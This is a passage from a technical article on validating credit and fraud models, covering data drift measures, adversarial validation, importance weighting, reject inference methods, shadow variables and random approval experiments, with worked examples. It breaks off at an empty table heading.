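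The Prediction Accuracy Index (PAI), which Taplin and Hunt (2019), in *The Population Accuracy Index*, proposed, allows for this. Because a model's coefficients are estimates, every prediction has some uncertainty, which is greater for people far from the bulk of the development data. The PAI is the average variance of the predictions for current cases, divided by the same average for the development cases. Taplin and Hunt treat a value below 1.1 as no significant deterioration and a value above 1.5 as a significant one. For a straight-line model with one characteristic, the formula is

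PAI = ½ × (1 + *V*current / *V*development)

where *V* is the average squared distance from the development sample's mean.

Taplin and Hunt divided a development sample of a normally distributed characteristic into ten equal bands and compared it with two current samples, each with a PSI of 0.25. In one, the standard deviation was 1.6 times as large as at development, and the PAI was 1.78. In the other, it was 0.67 times as large, and the PAI was 0.73, so the predictions were on average more certain than at development. A validator relying on the PSI would have treated the two changes alike.

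Du Pisanie and colleagues give a small counterexample. The development values are −2, 1 and 1, and the current values are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The PAI is 0.86, which is a passing result even though the samples have no value in common. This result is defensible if the relation is a straight line, since predicting at 1.2 is hardly riskier than predicting at 1. But the calculation assumes a straight line. If default risk jumps just above 1, the predictions will be wrong and the PAI will still be 0.86. The index is therefore most useful for detecting extrapolation, and a validator needs other evidence that the model has the right form.

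### Differences that appear only in combinations

Validators usually compare characteristics one at a time, but two samples can match on each characteristic even if no combination of characteristics appears in both. Suppose half the people in each sample own their home and half have been in their job for more than five years. The samples match on both characteristics, even if the homeowners are exactly the people with more than five years in their job in the development sample and exactly the other half among current applicants.

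| Home | Job | Development share | Current share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | Long-standing | 50% | 0% |
| Owned | Recent | 0% | 50% |
| Rented | Long-standing | 0% | 50% |
| Rented | Recent | 50% | 0% |

Taken alone, each trait splits 50/50 in both samples, so its PSI, chi-square statistic and Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap are all zero.

Comparing total scores can reveal such a difference. If each trait earns 20 points, everyone in the development sample has 0 or 40 points and every current applicant has 20. But changes that offset each other may not show up in the score. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a population in which people made fewer credit enquiries, which lowered their predicted risk, and held more credit cards elsewhere, which raised it. The PSI was 0.20 for the number of cards but only 0.02 for the groups based on predicted default, and the average probability of default barely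 changed.

Comparing the samples on every combination of characteristics is difficult because ten characteristics with five bands each make almost ten million combinations, most of which would contain no cases. The multivariate form of the PAI does not use bands. In an example from Taplin and Hunt, two characteristics rose and fell together in the development sample, while the current cases tended to be high on one and low on the other. The PAI was 0.93 and 1.02 for the characteristics separately and 5.43 for the two together.

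Another joint test turns the comparison into a prediction problem. Data scientists often call it adversarial validation.

1. The validator pools the two samples and labels each case "development" or "current". Whether anyone defaulted plays no part, so the test can use applicants who have only just applied.
2. The validator trains a classifier on part of the pool to predict the label from the characteristics.
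3. The classifier then scores the rest of the pool. The validator calculates the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen current case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen development case. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier could not separate the samples, and 1.0 means that it separated them perfectly.
4. To see what chance alone would produce, the validator shuffles the labels, trains the classifier again and repeats this many times.

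In the example of homes and jobs, a decision tree that uses both traits together would reach an AUC of 1.0. A logistic regression that only adds points for each trait would stay near 0.5, because neither trait is informative alone. A low AUC is therefore good evidence that the samples are similar only if the classifier was flexible enough to detect the differences that matter.

A high AUC can also be misleading. If the data include the application date, or an interest rate that is the same for everyone who applied that month, the classifier will separate the samples perfectly even if the applicants themselves are alike. The validator should remove such fields and then check which characteristics the classifier relied on. Large samples are a problem here too, since an AUC of 0.51 can be statistically significant but of no practical importance.

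### Comparing the data or comparing the predictions

All the measures so far except the PAI compare distributions. Some specialists think this is the wrong test, especially when a bank with few cases of its own wants to add data from other banks. A 2011 book by Engelmann and Rauhmeier found formal tests of similarity unhelpful for this purpose. They think the samples need only be similar enough for results from one to apply to the other.

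The argument is persuasive for pooled data, because a bank adds outside data partly to get kinds of cases it lacks. *Using Model Performance to Assess the Representativeness of Data for Model Development* (Kruger, Schutte and Verster, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose customers are aged 30 to 50. Outside data covering ages 20 to 60 would fail a strict comparison, but would help the bank build a model for a wider range of customers. Outside data with exactly the same distribution as the bank's own would only add more cases like those it already had.

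Kruger and colleagues instead test whether adding the outside data makes predictions worse for the bank's own cases. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the bank's own data at random into a part for building models and a part for testing them.
2. Build a model on the first part.
3. Add the outside data to that first part and build a second model of the same kind.
4. Compare the two models' errors on the bank's own test cases. If the second model has the smaller error, accept the outside data.
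5. If it does not, run a paired test on the errors for each case. If the difference is not statistically significant, accept the outside data as not atypical.

The case studies applied the method to loss given default, using data on company loans from Global Credit Data, an association through which banks pool their records. The first treated a random 958 of the 3,831 South African cases as the records of a hypothetical bank and the other 2,873 as the outside data. The model built with the outside data had a smaller average squared error on the bank's 191 test cases, so the data passed at the fourth step.

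This shows how to carry out the method, but the test is very easy because both sets of data were drawn at random from the same pool. The PAI result is more surprising, since the value for the bank's test cases against its own building cases was 0.86, although both were random parts of one sample. Kruger and colleagues had set a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for data typical of the bank's own, and they suggest that these limits may be too strict. *Data representativeness problem in credit scoring* (Ditrich, 2015) warns that a simple random split can itself leave the parts unrepresentative, more so than a stratified split, which draws separately from each group of cases.

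In the second case study, Kruger and colleagues built a model on 3,065 South African cases and tested it on another 766. They then added data from 42 other countries, one country at a time, but none reduced the error. They judged the data from 12 countries suitable for the South African model because the increase in error was not significant on either of two measures and the PAI was between 0.9 and 1.1.

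I would treat that list of 12 with caution, because the method favours small additions. The best result came from adding a country with 272 cases, which made up 8% of the combined data and could hardly change the model. The worst came from adding a country with 18,580 cases, or 86%. That country's loans may well have been less like South Africa's, but they could also have harmed the model more because there were so many of them. Giving each country the same total weight would separate the effect of dissimilarity from the effect of size.

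The fifth step has a related weakness, because failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that the models perform equally well, particularly with few test cases. A bank with only 50 test cases could accept almost any outside data. A safer approach would be to decide in advance how much worse the predictions may become, and to accept the outside data only if the results rule out a larger deterioration.

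Validators also need to check average losses separately. The country with the best result had an average loss more than 10% below South Africa's. Kruger and colleagues advise checking the level of losses when the data are for calibration, where a difference that large could make a bank's estimates too low.

For a decision about pooled data, a corrected version of this method is better evidence than a PSI because it measures the harm the bank is worried about. It cannot replace comparing distributions when the target population is new, because it needs test cases with known outcomes from the people the model will score. If a bank plans to start lending to the self-employed and its test cases include none, outside data could greatly improve or worsen its predictions for them without affecting the method's result.

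### When weighting can correct a different mix

After finding a difference, a validator has to decide whether it matters. As with the short credit records described earlier, a change in the mix of borrowers alone does little harm if the model is accurate for each group. The bank only has to update its forecast of total defaults.

A change in the mix of applicants does more harm when the model simplifies the true relationship. Suppose default risk falls steeply as income rises to $40,000 and then levels off, but the model uses a straight line. The line will fit best at the incomes where the development sample has most of its cases. If the new applicants have lower incomes, a different line would fit them better.

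Importance weighting corrects for this. The builders weight each development case by *w*, the ratio of its frequency in the target population to its frequency in the sample, so a case with a weight of 2 counts twice when they fit the model. A validator can apply the same weights to held-out loans to estimate how large the model's errors will be for the new mix of applicants.

When there are many characteristics, validators cannot count the frequency of each combination directly, but they can calculate the weights from the classifier used in the joint test. If the classifier estimates a probability *c* that a case with characteristics *x* comes from the current sample, the weight is *c* / (1 − *c*), multiplied by the number of development cases and divided by the number of current ones. In the earlier example, people with short credit records made up 20% of the development sample and 50% of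 the current one. If the samples are the same size, *c* for these people is 50/70 and the weight is 2.5, the same as direct counting gives.

Weighting makes the estimates less precise, because it relies more heavily on some cases than on others. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². With weights of 2.5 and 0.625, the bank's 22,000 loans provide about as much information as 14,080 unweighted ones, which is a reasonable loss. If only 1% of the loans had gone to people with short records, their weight would be 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 870. Half of the weighted sample would consist of 220 loans, with perhaps 31 defaults, so the bank would do better to collect more data.

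The correction is valid only if the difference is a covariate shift and the development sample contains every kind of person in the target population. The example of homes and jobs fails the second condition because no current applicant has a combination found among the past borrowers, so every past borrower would get a weight of zero. A validator who calculated the weights one trait at a time would give everyone a weight of 1 and wrongly conclude that nothing needed correcting.

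Kruger and colleagues report that Engelmann and Rauhmeier suggest simpler remedies for unrepresentative data. A bank can remove some cases from over-represented regions or industries, which is a rough form of weighting. It can restrict a characteristic to the range found in both samples. It can also reduce the influence of an unrepresentative characteristic or drop it from the model. Restricting the range makes the comparison fair, but leaves the bank without a tested model for applicants outside that range. The bank has to refuse these applicants, judge them by other means, or lend to a small number of them and observe the results.

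Weighting cannot correct a concept shift, because the weighted 2024 loans still have the old default rates. It also cannot correct for staff choosing borrowers based on impressions they did not record, because the weights depend only on recorded characteristics.

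## Rejected applicants and the attempt to infer their outcomes

A bank records a rejected applicant's income, debts and credit history but never learns whether that person would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The bank accepts 600, of whom 30 default, and rejects the other 400. If all 400 would have repaid, the default rate for everyone who applied is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If all 400 would have defaulted, it is 430 in 1,000, or 43%. The bank's records are consistent with both rates and every rate in between. More records of the same kind do not narrow this range, which is still 3% to 43% with a million applicants in the same proportions.

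Both extremes are implausible, but the bank can rule them out only by assuming something about the applicants it rejected. Methods of reject inference differ mainly in what they assume.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Much depends on whether the recorded characteristics fully explain the bank's decisions. Let *a* be 1 if the bank accepts an applicant and 0 if it doesn't, with *x* and *y* standing for characteristics and default as before. Outcomes are missing at random if

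P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *y*) = P(*a* = 1 | *x*)

Outcomes are missing at random if, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the bank is as likely to accept those who would default as those who would repay. Despite the name, the bank's decisions need not be random. A bank that rejects most people earning under $20,000 satisfies the condition if it records income and nothing else affects its decisions. The default rate among the low earners it accepted is then also the right estimate for those it rejected.

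Outcomes are missing not at random if the chance of acceptance still depends on the outcome *y* after allowing for *x*. The bank doesn't know *y* when it decides, so this dependence arises when its decisions reflect some unrecorded fact that also affects repayment.

If a lender always follows its scorecard, the outcomes of rejected applicants are missing at random. Kozodoi and colleagues add that this remains true if the lender changes scorecards, as long as it documents every change and knows exactly how it approved loans. It stops being true if the lender manually overrides the scorecard based on unrecorded information. It can also stop being true if a privacy law or a change of data supplier removes a characteristic that an earlier scorecard used.

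Kiefer and Larson explain in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring* that unrecorded impressions, like those of the branch staff described earlier, bias the data only if they predict default. A loan officer whose hunches don't predict default will reject some good customers, but the rejected applicants' outcomes will still be missing at random.

Verstraeten and Van den Poel's *The Impact of Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance and Profitability* examines a Belgian mail-order company that sold goods on credit. Fixed rules sent some orders to staff, who could override the credit score in either direction. Staff approved 2,009 orders that the score would have rejected, and 5.3% of these defaulted, compared with 1.6% of the orders that passed on the score alone. Both the staff and the score rejected another 3,228 orders. If the staff had any skill, those orders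 were riskier than the 2,009, but the company has no outcomes for them, so the difference can't be measured.

A validator can't tell from a bank's loan data which kind of missingness the data have, because testing for it would require the missing outcomes. The validator has to find out how the bank made its decisions, for example by asking how often staff overrode the scorecard and whether they recorded their reasons.

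### What each method assumes

Suppose the 400 rejected applicants have weaker applications than the 600 the bank accepted. A scorecard built on the accepted applicants predicts an average default rate of 8% for the rejected applicants, compared with the 5% observed among the accepted.

**Treating every reject as a default** gives a default rate of 43% for all applicants. The bank assumes that its old policy rejected no one who would have repaid, so the new scorecard largely reproduces the old decisions.

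**Extrapolation** applies the scorecard built on accepted applicants to the rejects. It predicts 32 defaults among them, for a total of 62, or 6.2%. Some lenders keep the predicted probabilities, while others label each reject good or bad by applying a cutoff. Either way, the lender assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that the pattern among accepted applicants continues into ranges where it made no loans.

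Kiefer and Larson show how the second assumption can fail. In their simulation, applicants had a risk measure from 1 to 20, and the bank lent only to those at 11 or below. A logistic regression fitted the existing loans well but predicted a default rate of 5.2% for applicants at 12, when the true rate was 4.1%. A bank relying on the regression might turn away profitable customers. The regression had the wrong shape, but with 11,000 loans a standard test detected this in fewer than a quarter of the simulated samples.

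**Reweighting** uses the importance weights described earlier to give more influence to accepted applicants who resemble the rejects. It also assumes that outcomes are missing at random, so a reweighted estimate should again be close to 6.2%. It requires some accepted applicants of every kind, but makes no assumption about the shape of the relation.

**Parcelling** assumes that rejects are riskier than accepted applicants with the same score. The bank sorts the rejects into score bands, chooses a default rate for each band and randomly labels that share of the band's rejects as defaults. If the bank sets the rates at 1.5 times the scorecard's predictions, it gets 48 defaults among the rejects and an overall default rate of 7.8%. Parcelling can handle outcomes that are missing not at random if the multiplier is right, but the bank can't determine the multiplier from its records.

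In **self-learning**, the bank builds a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label the rejected applicants with the most extreme predictions, adds them to the sample and repeats the process. This assumes that those predictions are correct. If they aren't, the errors enter the next model's data and can spread.

Kozodoi and colleagues extended the method in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) to try to limit the damage. Their version first removes the rejects least like the accepted applicants, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those most like the accepted applicants, because they add little information. A simple logistic regression then labels some of the remaining rejects, marking more as bad than as good. A more flexible model learns from the enlarged sample, and the process stops when its estimated performance no longer improves. *Balancing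 Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) takes a similar approach, combining a check for outliers with a requirement that predictions be confident.

**Selection models** come from the economist James Heckman's work in labour economics, where researchers observe wages only for people who have jobs. The lender estimates two equations together, one for acceptance and one for default, each with an error term for everything the records leave out. A negative correlation between the errors means that the unrecorded facts that helped people get accepted also made them less likely to default, so the model raises its estimate of the default rate among rejected applicants. The usual version assumes that the two errors have a joint normal distribution. The correlation is hard to estimate unless something affects acceptance but not default, such as an unusually strict branch manager.

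### The dispute over whether inference can work

The statisticians Hand and Henley raised the main objection to reject inference in a 1993 paper, *Can reject inference ever work?* Verstraeten and Van den Poel report that Hand and Henley considered reliable reject inference impossible because lenders reject people precisely for being different from those they accept. According to Kiefer and Larson, Hand and Henley's 1997 review accepted that reject inference could be productive with new information, and that assumptions about the form of the model were one possible source of it.

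Kiefer and Larson agree and show that inferred outcomes can make an estimate look more precise than it is. The 30 defaults among 600 loans give a default rate of 5%, with a standard error of 0.89 percentage points. Suppose the bank assumes that 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate, and adds 20 defaults and 380 repayments to its data. The estimate is still 5%, but the standard error appears to fall to 0.69 points, although the bank has learned nothing new about whether anyone repays. Kiefer and Larson point out that the bank could also add people who never applied, and make the standard error as small as it liked.

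The best argument for reject inference is that leaving rejects out of the data also requires an assumption. Leaving them out does no harm if outcomes are missing at random and the bank fits a logistic regression of the right form. But if the bank's staff turned down the worse risks among similar-looking applicants, the bank knows that default rates estimated from accepted loans are too low for the rejected applicants. Parcelling lets it raise the estimates for rejects, even if the multiplier is a guess. The model's builders may also have too few accepted borrowers with a particular characteristic to see that it matters, even though many rejects have it.

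*Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that some specialists still attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate improvements. Verstraeten and Van den Poel tried to measure the largest possible benefit by using the real outcomes of orders that the score had rejected. Including these outcomes improved predictions significantly but only modestly, and they thought a larger sample of accepted orders could probably reduce the bias too. Because the company's staff had chosen which of these orders to approve, the result may understate the benefit of knowing how the other rejected orders would have turned out.

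### A test on randomly approved loans

To test reject inference properly, researchers need outcomes for people the lender would normally reject, without staff choosing which of them get loans. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. The data covered 59,593 applications, with 2,409 characteristics for each. Monedo accepted 39,579 applications in the normal way, rejected 18,047 and approved another 1,967 at random. The researchers counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three consecutive months.

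Of the loans Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% went bad. In the random sample, 66% did.

Those figures imply that the file contains too few rejects to represent everyone who applied. Excluding the random sample, accepted applications make up 69% of the file and 39% of them were bad, so the overall bad rate could not reach 66% even if every reject had defaulted. But the paper also gives Monedo's historical acceptance rate as 20% to 40%. At those rates, an overall bad rate of 66% would require between 73% and 84% of the rejects to go bad, which is possible.

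The researchers first examined how well a lender can estimate a scorecard's performance before using it. They used four measures, including the AUC, which here measures how well the scorecard separates bad loans from good ones, and compared each estimate with the scorecard's actual performance in the random sample. Testing only on accepted applicants gave a typical error of 0.123 in the AUC, which is very large given that random guessing scores 0.5. Reweighting the accepted applicants did no better on the AUC, with an error of 0.128. It was somewhat more accurate on the bad rate among the applicants a scorecard would accept and on a version of the AUC for strict lending policies, the two measures the researchers consider most important to lenders.

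Their alternative, Bayesian evaluation, was the most accurate on all four measures. It reduced the error in the AUC to 0.011, and the error in the bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. It has four steps:

1. Combine accepted applicants, whose outcomes are known, with rejects from the same period, in the proportions in which the lender accepts and rejects people.
2. Give each reject a probability of default, taken from the original score or the current scorecard.
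3. Draw an outcome for each reject at random using that probability, so that a reject with a probability of 70% counts as bad in about seven draws out of ten.
4. Calculate the AUC, or any other measure, for the combined sample, then repeat the draws and average the results until the average settles.

Bayesian evaluation works even though its probabilities come from a scorecard with the same selection bias, because the test on accepted applicants leaves out the riskiest people completely, and a rough guess about them can be better than nothing. In simulations, it was more accurate than ignoring rejects even when the probabilities were badly distorted. It was less accurate when outcomes were missing not at random, but still better than the alternatives.

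The second experiment compared ways of building the scorecard by testing every version on the random sample. In the results below, the Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the bad rate is for the 20% to 40% of applicants that each scorecard rated safest. The average rank also includes the AUC for strict lending policies.

| Treatment of rejects | AUC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Bad rate among those accepted | Average rank |
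|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% | 1.72 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 0.180 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.184 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 0.183 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
| Ignoring rejects | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Extrapolation with a cutoff | 0.803 | 0.183 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 0.186 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
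| Bivariate probit (a selection model) | 0.744 | 0.212 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
| Autoencoder (a neural network that re-encodes the data to reduce bias) | 0.730 | 0.216 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
| Treating all rejects as bad | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% | 9.56 |

Parcelling, reweighting and the two-step Heckman model were hardly better than ignoring rejects. Bias-aware self-learning did better, with about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000. Treating all rejects as bad performed worst, even though most of them probably would have been bad loans.

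Selection models did poorly on Monedo's data but may work better for other lenders. Monedo approved loans automatically, so its outcomes were probably close to missing at random, and Heckman-type models often do badly in that case. In simulations, a Heckman model outperformed self-learning once staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions. Staff might override that many at a bank that relies heavily on branch interviews.

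The evidence for a modest gain from self-learning is good but comes from one lender with very high default rates. Several of the researchers worked for Monedo, and the two most successful methods were their own. The repeated trials all used the same 1,967 randomly approved applicants, so the reported standard errors understate how much the results might differ in a new sample.

Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the effect on profit, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default. Self-learning added $2.97 per loan, and Bayesian evaluation added $29.27 because it helped the lender choose what share of applicants to accept. The $29.27 figure is doubtful because it equals 7.8% of the loan, while the paper also puts the gain from Bayesian evaluation at no more than 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21. Even $21 is several times the gain from self-learning,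 which still supports the conclusion that better testing matters more than a corrected scorecard. That conclusion applies to a lender deciding how many people to accept, and a lender with a fixed acceptance rate would gain less from better testing.

Better testing is also the more useful result for a validator. The validator can add the rejects to the test without rebuilding the scorecard, try several assumptions about their default rates and see whether the scorecard is still acceptable.

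### Searching for a variable the lender did not use

When outcomes are missing not at random, statisticians sometimes look for a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts default but has no effect on acceptance once the outcome and the other characteristics are fixed.

For example, suppose the 1,000 applicants are alike in every recorded respect, but half of them have a trait that the lender never saw.

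| | Applicants | Accepted and repaid | Accepted and defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trait | 500 | 304 | 6 |
| With the trait | 500 | 266 | 24 |

Let *g* be the chance that the bank accepts someone who would repay and *b* the chance that it accepts someone who would default. Since the trait did not affect the decision, *g* and *b* are the same in both groups. Dividing the number of accepted people of each type by their chance of acceptance gives the total number of that type, so

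304/*g* + 6/*b* = 500 and 266/*g* + 24/*b* = 500

The solution is *g* = 0.633 and *b* = 0.3. The 30 accepted defaulters therefore imply 100 defaulters among all applicants, so the true default rate is 10%. This gives the bank a single answer within the range of 3% to 43% without lending to anyone it rejected.

The method works only if the trait predicts default reasonably well. If both groups had 285 repayments and 15 defaults, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. If the groups differed only slightly, a few chance defaults could change the answer greatly. The trait also must not have affected acceptance. If it had, *g* and *b* would differ between the groups, leaving two equations with four unknowns.

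Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found that a published study he had co-authored used a weak shadow variable. The data came from a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The original researchers chose months at the current address as the shadow variable because, of the bank's 13 characteristics, it had the least significant relation to acceptance. They did not check whether it predicted default, and it hardly did. Its test statistic was 0.33, below the 10 that Bücker requires.

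The original analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad one. Bücker's nominal 95% range, which is not claimed to have exactly 95% coverage, runs from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times. This covers almost everything from a bank that barely distinguishes good risks from bad to one that does so nearly perfectly.

No other characteristic would have worked. The four with no detectable effect on acceptance had test statistics for default of at most 3.0, below the standard of 10. Only the credit bureau score passed that standard, but it was also among the strongest influences on acceptance.

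LendingClub's data for 2014 gave the same result on a much larger scale, with 1,839,397 applications and 223,102 loans. All six recorded characteristics affected acceptance. The credit score was again the best predictor of default, but it was about five times as strongly related to acceptance as to repayment.

Bücker proves that this follows from selecting applicants with a scorecard built to predict the same outcome. The scorecard will use any characteristic that improves its predictions. That characteristic then affects applicants' scores and therefore their chances of acceptance, which disqualifies it as a shadow variable. A characteristic that doesn't affect the score avoids this problem, but usually because it doesn't help predict default.

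Using a characteristic only slightly in the scorecard doesn't help either. In Bücker's simulation, as the scorecard could use less of a characteristic's effect, both the characteristic's relevance to default and its effect on acceptance fell. It became a good shadow variable only when the scorecard could use none of its effect.

A shadow variable might still exist if the scorecard overlooks a pattern. For example, if default is highest among the youngest and oldest applicants, a scorecard that can only add or subtract points steadily with age may miss this. A shadow variable might also exist if the analyst wants to predict a different outcome from the one the scorecard was built for, or if the lender built the scorecard on a different population. But to recognise an overlooked pattern, the analyst has to know something about how default depends on the applicants' characteristics, which is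 what the method was supposed to help estimate.

### Reporting a range instead of a single rate

A lender without a shadow variable can still assume a limit on how different the rejected applicants might be and calculate the resulting range. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri uses a number, Γ, to limit how far the odds of default can differ between people with known and unknown outcomes who have the same recorded characteristics.

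The odds of default among accepted applicants are 30 to 570, or 1 to 19. If all 1,000 applicants have the same recorded characteristics, setting Γ = 2 means that the odds for rejected applicants can be at most double or half those odds, so their default rate lies between 2.6% and 9.5%. The rate for all applicants is then between 4.0% and 6.8%. With Γ = 1, rejected applicants have the same odds of default as accepted ones, and the overall rate is exactly 5%. The bank can't determine Γ from the data, but it can report how the range changes with Γ and ask whether staff judgement could plausibly have had a larger effect than a given Γ allows.

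Mansouri is interested in tail risk, the average error on the worst-predicted cases, as in the earlier comparison of LendingClub models. To check the bounds against known answers, Mansouri took completed loans and hid more than half of their outcomes in a way that made the odds of default differ by a factor of up to 3 between hidden and visible cases. With Γ = 3, and tail risk measured on the worst 5% of cases, the bounds ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. With Γ = 1, the method ranked every pair under each of two definitions of the tail, and 16 of those 120 rankings were wrong. It seems reasonable to leave some comparisons undecided to avoid those errors.

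Before Mansouri widened the bounds to allow for chance, they contained the true tail risk in only 11 to 14 of 20 trials for each model, even with the right Γ.

Bücker applied a similar limit to the German bank's scorecard, using only existing customers because the bank accepted so few new ones. Nine of the scorecard's coefficients were statistically significant when estimated from accepted applicants alone. When Bücker allowed good risks to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad risks with the same recorded characteristics, only one coefficient, for the worst class of credit bureau record, was still clearly different from zero. The apparent effects of the other eight might be due to chance and to how the bank chose its borrowers.

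Observing more outcomes can narrow such ranges quickly if the lender chooses the cases well. In Mansouri's experiment, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity when Mansouri chose the cases that most affected the bounds. Revealing the same number at random removed 16%. But those outcomes already existed because the borrowers had received loans, whereas a rejected applicant's repayment can be observed only if someone lends them the money.

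### Approving some applicants at random

A bank that never lends to the applicants it rejects lacks their repayment outcomes each time it rebuilds its scorecard. Each scorecard therefore determines which borrowers' outcomes are used to build the next one. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that the accuracy of loan models declines slightly when they are rebuilt this way.

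Reject inference can make the problem harder to see. According to Bücker, *The illusion of improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) found that reject inference can raise accuracy over repeated retraining while recall collapses. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly, and recall is the share of the cases it is meant to detect that it does detect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would default. A model that flags 100 people and catches 40 of the defaulters has an accuracy of 93% and a recall of 80%. A model that flags nobody has a recall of zero but an accuracy of 95%, so a validator who looked only at accuracy would prefer it.

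Random approval breaks the cycle by supplying some of the missing outcomes. The bank gives applicants it would otherwise reject a known chance of approval, then lends to those selected at random. The outcomes of the others are missing at random by design, because neither staff nor the scorecard decided which of these applicants got loans.

Suppose the bank approves 100 of its 400 rejects, chosen at random, and 15 default. The estimated default rate for rejects is then 15%, which implies 60 defaults among all 400. Adding the 30 defaults among accepted applicants gives an overall rate of 9%. Allowing for chance, the range is about 6% to 12%, much narrower than 3% to 43%.

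The cost of the experiment depends on how much the bank earns from good loans and loses on bad ones. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default loses $6,000, the bank breaks even at a default rate of 500/6,500, or 7.7%. The 85 good loans earn $42,500 and the 15 bad ones lose $90,000, so the bank spends a net $47,500 to get the information, or $475 per experimental loan.

A lender can lose less money on experimental loans by making them mainly to applicants it only just rejected. In Kiefer and Larson's simulation, the bank spread the same number of loans over risk levels 1 to 12 instead of 1 to 11. The predicted default rate at level 12 fell from 5.2% to 4.6%, closer to the true 4.1%, and the new loans gave a direct estimate of about 4.1%. Kiefer and Larson advise small steps near the cutoff, since a lender that accepts only people with a default risk below 5% has little need to know whether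 an applicant's risk is 60% or 70%.

That advice suits a bank deciding where to put its cutoff. A validator who wants to know how the scorecard performs on all applicants also needs some of the riskier ones. The bank could approve one in five of the people just below the cutoff and one in fifty of those further below, then count each person approved from the first group as five people and each from the second as fifty. This costs less than approving both groups at the same rate, but makes the estimate for the riskiest group less precise.

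Monedo's experiment was probably expensive. Under the profit assumptions that Kozodoi and colleagues used, which include average interest of 17.33%, a group of loans with a 66% bad rate would lose about $80 per loan, or about $158,000 across 1,967 loans. Monedo would have lost some of this money anyway, because the random sample included people it would normally have accepted.

Random approval can also harm borrowers. About two-thirds of the people Monedo approved at random fell at least three months behind, and missed payments can damage a person's credit record and add to their debts. This is a good reason to keep the loans small and the experiment no larger than necessary. But if the bank normally lends larger amounts, small experimental loans may default less often than the loans it wants to learn about.

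Random approval also can't provide outcomes for people who turn down the offer, or for people the bank can't lend to because of the law or a fixed policy. And it takes time, so if the invented bank starts approving applicants at random in early 2027, it won't have complete 24-month outcomes until early 2029. That is too late for the scorecard it wants to introduce in 2027 but in time for the next one.

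## Fraud models: missing, late and deliberately unbalanced data

A bank that runs a fraud model on card payments learns less about outcomes than a lender, which eventually learns what happened to every loan it makes. If the bank blocks a payment, it rarely finds out whether the cardholder or a thief was making it. If it approves a payment that looks suspicious, an investigator may phone the cardholder and find out within a day or so, but investigators have time for only a few calls. The bank assumes that any other approved payment was genuine if the customer hasn't disputed it after some weeks or months.

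Suppose a bank approves 10 million card payments in a month, of which 20,000 (0.2%) are fraudulent, and blocks another 40,000. A validator checking whether the month's data are suitable for developing a new model has to deal separately with the blocked payments, the investigators' choice of cases and the late complaints, because each needs a different remedy.

### Payments the bank blocked

Blocked payments can outnumber labelled ones in a training set. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2.06 million approved eBay payments from February 2026 with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. A large language model wrote the reward function, which depended on the actual outcome for approved payments and mainly on the score from eBay's newest risk model for blocked ones. This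 makes the method similar to the extrapolation that lenders use for rejected applicants.

When both models were set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the value the new model blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50% for a model trained only on approved payments. At 90%, the model trained only on approved payments did better in three of the four test months. The test could include only payments with known outcomes, so it is poor evidence of how well the new model classifies payments like those eBay used to block.

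*Virtual Control Group* (2022) tested reweighting approved payments to stand in for blocked ones, using a public file of 284,807 card payments. It found that weighting each approved payment by the inverse of its chance of being approved is a poor choice for fraud. A bank approves hardly any payments that look like the ones it blocks, so those few get very large weights.

The more reliable remedy is to let a random share of payments through, as some lenders do with loan applicants. *Software and methods for risk and fraud mitigation*, a patent filing that dates back to 2010, claims a method in which a computer picks transactions at random and processes them without the active fraud rules.

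If the bank in the example lets through 1% of the 40,000 payments it would have blocked, and 300 of those 400 prove fraudulent, it can estimate that 75% of its blocks are right, with a range of about 71% to 79% allowing for chance. At the 75% rate, the 40,000 payments include about 30,000 frauds, or 60% of the 50,000 attempted, and about 10,000 genuine payments. At an average of $100 each, the 300 frauds let through cost $30,000. The results arrive in months, whereas loan outcomes take two years. The validator should check that no later rule blocks the same payments, because that would remove them from the sample again.

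### Cases the investigators chose

The standard study of investigators' labels is now nearly a decade old. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day, always the ones the model ranked as most suspicious, and that the labels of all other payments arrived seven days later. They then trained classifiers on different sets of labels and counted how many of the 100 cards had really suffered fraud. These are the results for 2014–2015:

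| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC over all payments |
|---|---|---|
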